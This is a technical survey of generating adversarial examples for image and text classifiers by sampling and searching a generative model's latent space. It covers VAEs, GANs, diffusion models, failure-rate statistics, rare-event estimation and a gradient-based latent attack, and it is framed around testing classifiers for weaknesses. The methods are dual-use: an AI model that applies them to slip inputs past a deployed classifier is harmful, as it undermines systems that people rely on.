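# Generating adversarial examples by sampling a generative model's latent prior

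## Adversarial examples, generative models and latent vectors

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning classifier gets wrong although people recognise it easily. Most researchers make one by taking an existing input, such as a photograph with a known label, and altering it slightly until the classifier's answer changes. A generative model can instead produce adversarial examples without an original input, because it turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a new image, text or other input. One can draw latent vectors at random, decode them and keep the resulting inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Attackers can use this method to get past a classifier, and testers can use it to find weaknesses before attackers do. Most work so far concerns images.

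Much of the difficulty of generating adversarial examples without an original input comes from having to replace two things that the input would supply.

### What the original input supplies

Let $f$ be the target classifier (the model under attack or test) and $x_0$ an image with a known label. The usual attack looks for an image $x$ such that $\|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon$ and $f(x) \neq f(x_0)$, for a small $\epsilon$. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of the change. Researchers mostly use $\ell_\infty$ (the largest change to any one pixel value), $\ell_2$ (Euclidean distance) or $\ell_0$ (the number of pixels that differ). NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise defines adversarial examples as modified test samples that resemble the original.

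The original image comes with a label that somebody has already checked, and images within a small ball around the original presumably share that label. A stop sign with an invisible change to its pixels is still a stop sign. A researcher can therefore score an attack without inspecting the images it produces, because if $f$ classified the original correctly, any change in its answer is an error.

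How the search for $x$ runs depends on access. An attacker with white-box access knows the whole system, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients through it. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the inside and can at most send inputs and read the answers. The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. One step of it is

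$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x_0+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss, $\theta$ its parameters, $y$ the known label, $\alpha$ the step size and $S$ the set of allowed changes. Each step changes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then moves the image back into the allowed region if the step took it outside.

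Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence: the developer runs it during training and teaches the classifier the correct labels for the results. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x_0,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x_0+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Their best network for MNIST, the standard collection of small handwritten digits, stayed above 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. A certified defence adds a proof that, for a given input, no change smaller than $\epsilon$ alters the prediction.

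These forms of adversarial training and certified defence both rely on a labelled $x_0$ and a limit on how much it can change. A classifier could be robust inside the ball around every test image and still misclassify a clear digit that lies outside all of those balls.

### Two formal definitions

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) starts from that gap and uses a stop sign as an example. An attacker can put stickers on an existing sign, but can also manufacture a new one, with a different font or a smaller size, designed to fool the classifier. Drivers would still read it as a stop sign, and defences against small changes do not apply to it.

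To define both cases they introduce an oracle $o$, which gives the correct label of any image in its domain $\mathcal{O}$. In practice the oracle is human judgement, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images that look realistic to people. The classifier $f$, by contrast, returns a label for any image whatever, including pure noise. Let $\mathcal{T}\subset\mathcal{O}$ be a set of test images. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

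$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x\in\mathcal{O} \mid \exists\, x_0\in\mathcal{T}:\ \|x-x_0\|\le\epsilon \ \wedge\ f(x_0)=o(x_0)=o(x)\neq f(x)\},$$

and the unrestricted ones are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x\in\mathcal{O} \mid o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

The chain in the first formula means, from left to right, that the classifier labels the original image correctly, the change preserves the true label, and the classifier mislabels the altered image. Any $x$ in $\mathcal{A}_p$ belongs to $\mathcal{O}$ and satisfies $o(x)\neq f(x)$, the last link of its chain. The second definition requires only these two conditions, so $\mathcal{A}_p\subset\mathcal{A}_u$.

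The second set, $\mathcal{A}_u$, is much larger and includes inputs that few people would think of as attacks, such as an ordinary test image that the classifier misclassifies. Its definition doesn't require an adversary, a method or a starting point, so it suits randomly sampled inputs.

The definition does not provide a way to determine $o(x)$. For images in $\mathcal{A}_p$, the original's label gives the answer, but a new image has no such label, as Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) point out when they adopt the same formula in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. Both groups solve this problem with a generative model that produces images of a requested class. If the model reliably draws 7s when asked for a 7, the requested class can serve as the label. In the ideal case Song and colleagues describe, a generator $g(z,y)$ takes a latent vector $z$ and a class $y$,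 covers all of $\mathcal{O}$ and always draws the requested class. Finding every unrestricted adversarial example would then amount to finding every pair $(z,y)$ with $f(g(z,y))\neq y$.

No real generator is ideal, so the intended label (the class requested) can differ from the true label (the class that people assign to the result). When they differ, an apparent classifier error may be a generator error. How often this happens depends partly on how the generator works.

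### Latent vectors and the variational autoencoder

A generator is a network $g$ that maps a latent vector $z$ to an input. The prior is the fixed distribution from which latent vectors are drawn, usually a standard Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, under which the entries of $z$ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The latent vector is typically much shorter than the image it produces. Its entries can be thought of as hidden factors such as shape, colour or style, although one entry rarely corresponds to a single such factor.

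The older autoencoder shows why drawing codes from a Gaussian doesn't work with every decoder. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. Training minimises the difference between the image and its reconstruction. An autoencoder compresses well, but *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a random code usually decodes to something meaningless. Training doesn't constrain where the codes lie, so they may form scattered clumps, and the decoder learns only from codes in those clumps.

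The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, repairs this. Its encoder assigns to each image $x$ a small Gaussian cloud $q(z|x)$ instead of a single point, with means $\mu_j$ and variances $\sigma_j^2$ that depend on the image. Training draws a $z$ from the cloud, decodes it and maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

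The first term is higher when the decoder reconstructs the image more accurately. If the decoder's output is Gaussian with a fixed variance, maximising this term is equivalent to minimising squared error. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for the image is from the prior $p(z)$. The whole expression is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the image, so raising it helps fit the model to the data.

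With Gaussian clouds and a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2\big).$$

The KL term grows when the mean of an image's latent Gaussian moves away from zero. It also grows without limit as a variance shrinks towards zero, so the encoder can't give each image its own isolated point. The Gaussians therefore stay near the origin, keep some width and overlap, and together they roughly fill the region where $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ puts most of its mass. The decoder trains on samples from this region, so a new draw from $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$, which will probably land there too, will probably decode to something sensible.

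The same overlap causes the VAE's best-known fault, blurry images. Where clouds from different images cover the same $z$, the decoder that minimises squared error outputs an average of those images. This is a problem for adversarial testing because a blurred image halfway between a 4 and a 9 has no clear true label, so a classifier can't really be wrong about it.

### GANs, conditional generators and diffusion models

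The generative adversarial network (GAN) of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, drops the encoder and sets two networks against each other. The generator $g$ turns $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image came from the training data and not from $g$. The two play the game

$$\min_g \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}[\log(1-D(g(z)))],$$

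which Goodfellow and colleagues compare to counterfeiters and police. They prove that, given unlimited capacity, the game has its optimum exactly where the generator's images follow the same distribution as the data. Real training is unstable. The generator may also collapse many latent vectors onto nearly the same image, and sampling from such a generator would expose a classifier's errors on only a few kinds of input. (The word "adversarial" in the name refers to the game between the two networks and has nothing to do with adversarial examples.)

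A plain GAN gives no control over which images it generates. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, added that control by feeding the class label $y$ to both the generator and the discriminator. Their conditional generator turned 100 random numbers and a label into a 784-pixel MNIST digit of the requested class. A later version, the auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), adds a classifier that predicts the class of each image, and trains the generator to make this prediction match the requested class. Song and colleagues build on the AC-GAN, and Dunn and colleagues combine it with the original conditional design. This training makes the intended label more likely to be the true one but doesn't guarantee it, because the predictions come from another network rather than from people.

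A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed process that adds noise to training images in many small steps. Sampling starts from Gaussian noise, which serves as the latent vector, and ends with a clean image. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, describes diffusion models as the driving force behind the current state of the art.

### What authors mean by "unrestricted"

Song and colleagues first called their inputs "generative adversarial examples" and later changed the name. In the same year, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which the attacker may submit any image of a bird or a bicycle, however made. The attacker wins if all the human judges agree on what the image shows and the model confidently gives the other answer. Brown and colleagues explicitly include guess-and-check attacks, which try inputs until the model gets one wrong.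 Sampling latent vectors from a prior is a form of guess-and-check in which a generator produces the inputs.

Later papers have used the term in several ways. In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) attribute to Song and colleagues a narrower definition, which covers outputs $g(z^*)$ that the classifier gets wrong, where $z^*$ lies within a small distance of another latent vector $z$ whose image has the same true label and is classified correctly. This roughly describes how Song and colleagues search, since their attack penalises distance from a sampled starting point, but it isn't their definition. Plain sampling draws from the prior and keeps the outputs that the classifier gets wrong. Song and colleagues' definition includes all of these that have a clear true label, while the narrower one includes only those with a correctly classified latent neighbour of the same true label. Wang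 and colleagues also state that their version contains all perturbation-based examples, which doesn't follow, because an altered test photograph need not be an output of the generator.

Dunn and colleagues widen the definition instead. They keep the formula but let $\mathcal{O}$ include any input with a recognisable class, realistic or not, so an obviously synthetic 7 counts as long as people read it as a 7. This seems the better choice for testing a classifier, because an answer is wrong if it contradicts the label people agree on, even when the input is unrealistic. Realism affects how likely the error is to matter in use.

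Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for human evaluation, complain that discussions of the term lack precision. Their definition starts with a reference image that the classifier labels correctly. The altered image must keep its human label, fool the classifier and look about as unmodified to people as real images do. They say they leave out inputs made without a reference image for simplicity. But *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) uses the same term for realistic new inputs generated from scratch, which Fazlija and colleagues exclude. Readers who see the term in a recent abstract therefore can't tell from it whether there was an original image.

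*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) defines unrestricted examples as generator outputs for class $y$ that the classifier does not label $y$. This definition uses the intended label in place of the oracle's, so it assumes that the generator's output matches the intended class. If the generator produces a 1 when conditioned on 7 and the classifier labels it 1, the definition counts this correct classification as a successful attack.

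For inputs drawn from a generator, the workable definition of an unrestricted adversarial example is a recognisable input whose true label differs from the target classifier's prediction, whether or not it resembles any existing input. This definition combines Song and colleagues' formula with Dunn and colleagues' domain.

### Attacks on generative models themselves

A related line of research shares much of this vocabulary but studies attacks on the generative model itself. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a scenario in which two people with the same VAE save bandwidth by sending each other latent vectors instead of pictures. (This is Dawn Song, not the Yang Song of the 2018 definitions.) An attacker gets the sender to pick a subtly altered picture of a kitten, which the encoder turns into a latent vector that decodes into a different image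 of the attacker's choosing, such as a request for money. This attack targets the VAE through its encoder, whereas sampling from a latent prior uses the generator to find inputs that a separate classifier gets wrong, and doesn't need an encoder.

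## Drawing latent vectors from the prior and keeping the failures

Plain sampling uses the generator as an endless supply of test inputs and keeps the ones that the target classifier gets wrong. With a conditional generator $g$, one round goes as follows:

1. Draw a latent vector $z$ from the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$.
2. Choose a class $y$, either at random or because that class is of interest.
3. Decode the pair into an input $x = g(z,y)$.
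4. Send $x$ to the target classifier $f$ and read its answer.
5. If $f(x)\neq y$, keep $x$. Otherwise discard it.

The tester repeats this until there are enough failures or the budget runs out. This requires only black-box access to $f$, without gradients. The draws are independent, so they can run in parallel. The kept inputs are also a fair sample of the failures, in which each kind appears about as often as the generator produces it. A search that climbs from one starting point towards an error doesn't give a fair sample, because it tends to return whichever errors lie nearby.

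Step 5 relies on the intended label, so the generator's own errors count as failures too.

### How many draws a failure takes

The failure rate is

$$p = \Pr_{z,y}\big[f(g(z,y)) \neq y\big].$$

Let $m$ be the average number of draws up to and including the first failure. The tester always makes one draw. With probability $1-p$ it isn't a failure, and they need another $m$ draws on average. So $m = 1 + (1-p)\,m$, which gives $m = 1/p$. A failure rate of 1% means 100 draws per failure on average, but the wait varies a lot. The chance of seeing no failure in 100 draws is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, and a tester who wants a 95% chance of at least one failure needs 299 draws.

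Suppose that $n$ draws produce no failure at all. The probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Any $p$ for which this falls below 5% is one that the tester can rule out at 95% confidence, which leaves

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. A thousand clean draws put the failure rate below about 0.3%, and a million put it below about 3 in a million. A clean run of any length is compatible with some failures. If a classifier handled a billion inputs a day and those inputs resembled the generator's, a clean run of a million draws would still leave room for 3,000 errors a day.

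When failures do turn up, the natural estimate of $p$ is the share of draws that failed. Its relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}},$$

the formula with which Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, explain why rare failures are expensive to measure. To get the error down to 10% of $p$, the tester needs about $100/p$ draws, or roughly 100 observed failures. That is 10,000 draws at a failure rate of 1% and ten million at 0.001%.

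### Measured failure rates

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) provide the clearest measurement for text in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*. They trained conditional VAEs on two sets of film reviews, from Rotten Tomatoes and IMDB. The decoder generates a review word by word from a Gaussian latent vector and a code for positive or negative sentiment. The target was TextCNN, a convolutional network common in commercial text classification. Of 50,000 texts generated by the ordinary VAE, 10.3% fooled TextCNN on one dataset and 20.1% on the other.

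With 50,000 draws, the sampling error is under 0.2 percentage points, so these figures precisely measure how often the classifier disagrees with the intended label. They probably overstate how often the classifier is actually wrong. Ren and colleagues read 100 texts from each version of their generator and found that the ordinary VAE's texts had the intended sentiment much less often than texts from the versions they then trained against the classifier. They also noted that the ordinary VAE's successful texts tended to be neutral, and a classifier that calls a neutral review negative has not clearly made a mistake.

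Image generators give lower failure rates. In *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024), a diffusion model trained on MNIST with class labels produced digits that a classifier assigned to the intended class 99.5% of the time, a failure rate of about 0.5%. The rate varied by digit, and the classifier classified 2% of the intended 7s as 3s. The experiment was a check that the generator worked, and the 0.5% could equally be an estimate of the generator's errors, because the count alone doesn't separate them from the classifier's.

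For photographs, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, sampled from Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, with prompts such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". They tested a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They counted only serious errors, judged by whether the classifier's top three predictions shared a parent category with the true label in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Mistaking one breed of domestic cat for another would not normally count. They also picked one wrong label for each class and measured how often the classifier predicted it.

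| Generated inputs | What counts as a failure | Failure rate | Average draws per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, conditional VAE | wrong sentiment | 10.3% and 20.1% | 10 and 5 |
| MNIST digits, diffusion model | wrong digit | 0.5% | 200 |
| Persian cats, Imagen | serious error | 0.11% | 910 |
| Flies, Imagen | serious error | 0.48% | 210 |
| Crayfish, Imagen | serious error | 0.93% | 110 |
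| Persian cats, Imagen | answer "snow leopard" | 0.00022% | 450,000 |
| Flies, Imagen | answer "bee" | 0.0014% | 71,000 |
| Crayfish, Imagen | answer "chainlink fence" | 0.00047% | 210,000 |

Finding some error in a photograph classifier therefore takes a few hundred images, but finding a particular error can take far more. Wiles and colleagues sampled until they had 20 images with the chosen wrong answer, which takes about nine million images at the rate for snow leopards.

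A failure rate is an average over the whole prior, so it can be low even if the classifier fails often in small regions. In the same experiments, the rate of serious errors rose from 0.93% to 6.31% when the prompt placed the crayfish in a net, and the rate of "chainlink fence" labels rose to 1.73%. Flies on flowers produced serious errors in 4.11% of images, nine times the rate for flies in general.

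Published figures for how often a classifier gets images drawn from the prior wrong are hard to find, partly because many test generators discard those draws. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) starts each search from a sampled latent vector and draws again if the classifier gets the first image wrong. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) ends the run and returns nothing in that case. Both search for a small change that turns a right answer into a wrong one, so they cannot use a draw that is misclassified from the start, whereas plain sampling keeps it. Anyone who runs such a tool could report the failure rate without any extra sampling by counting the rejected starts.

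### Where Gaussian draws land

The density of a standard Gaussian is highest at the origin, which suggests that most draws should land near it. In many dimensions almost none do. The amount of space at distance $r$ from the origin grows like $r^{d-1}$, where $d$ is the length of the latent vector, and this growth outweighs the fall in density until $r$ is large. The length of $z$ has the density

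$$h(r) \propto r^{d-1} e^{-r^2/2},$$

known as the chi distribution, with its peak at $r=\sqrt{d-1}$. The spread around the peak is about 0.7 however large $d$ becomes.

For $d=100$, the typical length is therefore close to 10, and 99% of draws have a length between 8.2 and 11.8. A draw shorter than 5 occurs about once in $10^{15}$ draws, and one longer than 15 about once in $10^{11}$. Ordinary draws come from a thin shell, so plain sampling in practice never tests the generator at the centre or in the far tail.

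The shell matters less in small latent spaces. With $d=9$, the typical length is about 2.9, so a spread of 0.7 is about a quarter of the length.

People who generate images often narrow the distribution further by truncation. They choose a cut-off, say 2, and redraw any entry of $z$ whose absolute value exceeds it. The images usually look cleaner and more typical, but they are less varied. A single Gaussian entry stays within 2 about 95.4% of the time, but all 100 entries do so in only 0.95% of draws, so a failure rate measured with truncated latent vectors describes only about one hundredth of the prior. The truncated vectors are also shorter, with a typical length of 8.8 instead of 10, and around 95% of ordinary draws are longer than 8.8.

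Maryam and colleagues use a milder limit, which they take from Dunn and colleagues. They record the smallest and largest latent values seen during the generator's training, and during their search they set any value outside that range to the nearest bound. This rarely affects an ordinary draw. It is meant to stop repeated mutation from moving a latent vector into regions where the generator produces unrealistic images.

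A latent vector of ordinary length can still decode badly. The Gaussians that a VAE's encoder assigns to the training images cover the prior only roughly, and they can leave gaps where $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ has fair probability but the encoder placed no training image. The decoder was never trained on latent vectors from these gaps. A GAN doesn't have such gaps because it trains on draws from the prior itself. But its output changes continuously with $z$, so any path between latent vectors that decode to two different kinds of object must pass through images that are somewhere in between.

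Diffusion models have bad regions too. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) describes latent vectors that decode to distorted images even though they have the mean, spread and histogram of an ordinary Gaussian draw and pass a normality test. A tester therefore can't screen them out by checking the length of $z$. They lie in connected regions where any latent vector gives a similar distortion, and random sampling also reaches these regions. If the distortion leaves no recognisable object, the classifier's prediction is neither right nor wrong, but step 5 of plain sampling still records a failure.

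A generator can also miss parts of the real data. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for generating rare test images, compared three kinds of VAE by coverage, the share of real test images that have at least one generated image close to them in the feature space of a separate image network. On MNIST, a basic VAE covered 14.5% of the test images, and a VAE trained with a better estimate of the output variance covered 75.6%. On TaxiNet, a set of photographs of airport runways, the basic VAE covered 0.3% and a two-stage VAE covered 89.7%. In the two-stage VAE, a second VAE learns the distribution of the first one's latent codes, which brings the samples closer to the prior. A low failure rate on the basic VAE's images would have been very little evidence of how the classifier performs on runways.

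### Reaching rare inputs on purpose

Almost all the inputs that plain sampling produces are common. Drawing many latent vectors and keeping only the rare ones means discarding almost all of them. Dola and colleagues instead construct latent vectors directly in the unlikely parts of the prior. They use combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering for systems with too many combinations of settings to test them all. Testers make sure that every combination of values for any two or three settings occurs in at least one test.

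The method first divides each dimension of the latent space into intervals of equal probability, 20 in most experiments. This splits a $k$-dimensional space into $20^k$ boxes, too many to sample every one. The method therefore builds a table, called a covering array, in which each row specifies one box by giving an interval for each dimension. For any three dimensions, every feasible combination of their intervals appears in at least one row. The VAE for MNIST has 9 latent dimensions, so there are 84 ways to choose three of them. Each choice has 8,000 combinations of intervals, for a total of 672,000. Because each row covers 84 of these, fewer than 15,000 rows are enough.

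The method controls rarity by adding a limit on the length of $z$. It uses the chi distribution to turn a probability into a pair of radii. For example, if a band holds 99% of draws, 0.5% fall closer to the centre and 0.5% fall further out. The rarest setting uses the region inside the 99.9999% band but outside the 99.99% band. This region is two thin shells, one near the centre and one far from it, which together hold about one draw in 10,000. The array includes only boxes that intersect the chosen shells.

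The method then picks a point in each box according to the Gaussian density there. If the point falls outside the shell, a constraint solver moves it. The solver works with squared coordinates, which keeps the problem simple by turning the condition on length into a limit on their sum. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, the shell lies between radii 2.898 and 3.255, and the sampled point is too close to the origin. The solver returns squared coordinates of 0.04 and 9, and restoring the signs gives the point $(-0.2, 3)$, whose length is about 3.01. Finally, the generator decodes all the points. Since every latent dimension has the same distribution, swapping the array's columns gives a new, equally complete set of tests without building another array.

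Dola and colleagues' method needs far fewer tests than random sampling to cover the rare region. For MNIST, an hour of random sampling produced 1.5 billion latent vectors, of which 158,000 landed in the rarest shells and covered 88% of the three-way combinations. Their method covered all the combinations with 16,100 tests in 74 seconds. For ordinary inputs the advantage was smaller, with 14,600 tests against 100,000 for random sampling.

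Rare inputs also revealed more faults on most datasets. When tests came from the rarest shells of the prior instead of its ordinary 99%, the share that revealed faults rose from 5.2% to 19.6% on MNIST, from 18.6% to 24.6% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), from 24.4% to 27.0% on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and from 12.9% to 17.0% on TaxiNet. It stayed at 6.0% on Udacity, a set of simulated driving scenes.

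These shares depend on an unusual definition of a fault. For the three classification datasets, Dola and colleagues trained two networks on the same data and counted a fault whenever the networks gave different answers. This method misses an error when both networks give the same wrong answer. When they disagree about an image with a clear class, at least one must be wrong, but if the image is ambiguous, the disagreement may not indicate an error. Ambiguous images are likely to be more common in the tails of the prior, which could account for part of the rise on MNIST. The measurements of realism don't show whether it does, because they cover only ordinary inputs. The researchers expect inputs from far enough into the tail to stop resembling the training data.

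*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that the method looks for rare inputs instead of the classifier's weaknesses, and that rare inputs may not expose those weaknesses. The Udacity result supports this objection, but the MNIST result goes against it. Rarity seems to be a useful guide to errors in some domains, so a tester would have to check whether it is useful in each one.

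Rare inputs hardly affect the overall failure rate. The rarest shells contain about one ten-thousandth of the prior's probability, so even a failure rate of 19.6% inside them adds only 0.002 percentage points to the total. They are tested to find kinds of failure that plain sampling would miss.

### Estimating very small failure rates

A tester may also want the number $p$ itself when it is too small for counting. Importance sampling draws latent vectors from a different distribution $q$, chosen so that failures are common, and corrects for the change by weighting:

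$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{f(g(z_i,y))\neq y\}\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}, \qquad z_i\sim q.$$

Here $p(z)$ is the density of the prior. A failure that $q$ produces more often than the prior would counts for less than one. The estimate is unbiased as long as $q$ can produce every failure, because sampling from $q$ introduces a factor of $q$ that cancels the one in the denominator.

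An artificial case shows how much this can save. Suppose that the classifier fails whenever one particular coordinate of $z$ exceeds 4. The failure rate is then 0.0032%, and plain sampling needs about 32,000 draws per failure. If $q$ is a Gaussian with the same spread but with that coordinate centred on 4, half of the draws fail. For a shift by any vector $\mu$, the weight is

$$\frac{p(z)}{q(z)} = e^{-\mu\cdot z + \|\mu\|^2/2},$$

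which equals $e^{-8}$, or 0.00034, at the edge of the failure region. A thousand weighted draws estimate the failure rate with a relative error of about 7%. Plain sampling needs seven million draws for the same precision.

Unlike in that example, the tester usually doesn't know where the failures are, and a poor $q$ gives a few draws enormous weights or misses some failures entirely. Kruse and colleagues address this for normalizing flows, which are invertible generators that let one compute the latent vector of any output. They map some known failures into the latent space and enclose them in the smallest possible ellipsoid. A standard procedure then adjusts $q$ in rounds. In each round, it draws a batch, keeps the draws closest to the ellipsoid and fits a new $q$ to them. They argue that this works better in latent space than in the original space because the Gaussian prior has a simple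 shape, whereas real outcomes often form separate clusters with almost nothing in between.

Their tests used simulated vehicles instead of classifiers, with failure rates between 0.4% and 0.7%. For a racing car taking a corner, the latent method underestimated the failure rate by 4% after about 30,000 samples, with little variation between runs. For a small robot, it overestimated the rate by 48%. For a system that pulls a fighter jet out of a dive, it underestimated the rate by about 61%, while the same procedure in the original space missed the failures almost completely. The jet experiment used 300,000 samples, and by the formula for relative error, plain sampling with that many draws would have been off by about 3%. Plain sampling would also have done better than the latent method on the robot. At failure rates near 1%, there is little reason to use a more elaborate method than plain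 sampling.

Multilevel splitting needs no guess about where the failures are. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. It requires a score that shows how close the classifier is to failing, such as

$$s(z) = \max_{i\neq y}\big(\ell_i - \ell_y\big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the classifier's output for class $i$ before it converts the outputs to probabilities. The score is negative when the classifier answers $y$ and reaches zero at the point of failure. With rising levels $-\infty = L_0 < L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$, the failure rate factorises:

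$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr\big(s(z)\ge L_k \mid s(z)\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

The algorithm starts with a population of draws from the prior and sets the first level so that a fixed fraction of them, say the top tenth, lies above it. It replaces the rest with copies of the survivors, then moves every copy at random, accepting only moves that stay above the level, until the copies have spread out. It repeats this with each new level and multiplies the fractions together to estimate the failure rate. A failure rate of one in a million takes six levels of one tenth each. With 1,000 latent vectors and ten moves per vector at each level, the algorithm decodes about 51,000 inputs, and the relative error would be around 23% if the moves made the copies fully independent. Plain sampling would need about 18 million draws for the same error. Since a classifier might never fail, Webb and colleagues have the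 algorithm stop and return zero once the running product falls below a chosen minimum.

Webb and colleagues' own image example uses small random changes to a given MNIST digit, but their method accepts any input distribution. With a generator, the moves should take place among latent vectors, where the density is known. A convenient move for a Gaussian prior is

$$z' = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}\,z + \beta\,\xi, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I),$$

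with a small $\beta$. If $z$ follows the prior, so does $z'$, so the moves keep the latent vectors in the shell where ordinary draws lie, and the algorithm only has to check the score.

Researchers have run splitting on learned generators in other fields. *Fast ABC with joint generative modelling and subset simulation* (2021) applies splitting, which engineers call subset simulation, to a generative model's latent space to infer the conditions that produced a set of measurements. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) uses splitting to find failures, trains a normalizing flow to learn their distribution, and then uses the flow as $q$ for importance sampling.

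*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) builds the correction into a diffusion model's generation process. The algorithm starts with a population of Gaussian noise samples and, at each denoising step, pushes them towards the rare event. The push shifts that step's random noise by a vector $m$, and the algorithm multiplies the sample's weight by $e^{-m\cdot\varepsilon - \|m\|^2/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the unshifted noise. This is the weight from the example above, applied in many small steps. When a few samples hold most of the total weight, the algorithm copies the samples with high weights and drops those with low weights. The paper proves that the resulting estimate is correct on average for any choice of push, though a bad push makes it noisier.

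In a test on a climate model, the method estimated the probability of rare spells of heat and drought in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. It was 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain sampling for probabilities between 0.1% and 0.001%. Like these events, a classifier error occurs when a score crosses a threshold, so the method should also work on classifiers that provide gradients. It estimates probabilities under the diffusion model, which equal real-world probabilities only as far as the model matches the world.

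Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, faced a related difficulty when estimating the probability that a small language model ranks a given word fragment first. These probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and importance sampling over input texts often found no such case and returned zero. They therefore fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and ran multilevel splitting on it. Splitting is unbiased for the fitted distribution, but that distribution only approximates the real activations, so some bias remains. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, their method beat the strongest alternative on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate.

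## Searching near a sampled latent vector

Plain sampling discards every draw that the target classifier gets right, which can be more than 99 in 100 for a good image classifier. Latent search starts from one of these draws and changes the latent vector a little at a time until the decoded input fools the classifier.

### Song and colleagues' attack

Song and colleagues search by gradient descent, which requires white-box access to the target classifier $f$. Suppose that the attacker wants an image that people read as a 3 and the classifier reads as an 8. The intended label is then $y=3$ and the target class is $t=8$. The attack runs as follows:

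1. Draw a latent vector $z^0$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$.
2. Set $z = z^0$.
3. Decode $g(z,y)$, compute a loss $\mathcal{L}$ and update $z \leftarrow z - \alpha\nabla_z\mathcal{L}$. Repeat this $T$ times.
4. Decode the final $z$. If $f$ answers $t$, return the image. Otherwise go back to step 1 and draw a new $z^0$.

Song and colleagues used between 100 and 500 descent steps per start. Their algorithm sets no limit on the number of restarts, so the classifier predicts the target class for every image the algorithm returns.

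The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f(t\mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big) \;-\; \lambda_2\log c(y\mid g(z,y)).$$

Here $f(t\mid x)$ is the probability the target classifier assigns to class $t$, $d$ is the length of the latent vector, and $c$ is the auxiliary classifier Song and colleagues trained together with their AC-GAN generator.

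The fooling term, $-\log f(t\mid g(z,y))$, falls as $f$ becomes more confident in the wrong class. If descent minimized only this term, every starting point might lead to the same image, or the generator might draw a real 8, which $f$ would classify correctly.

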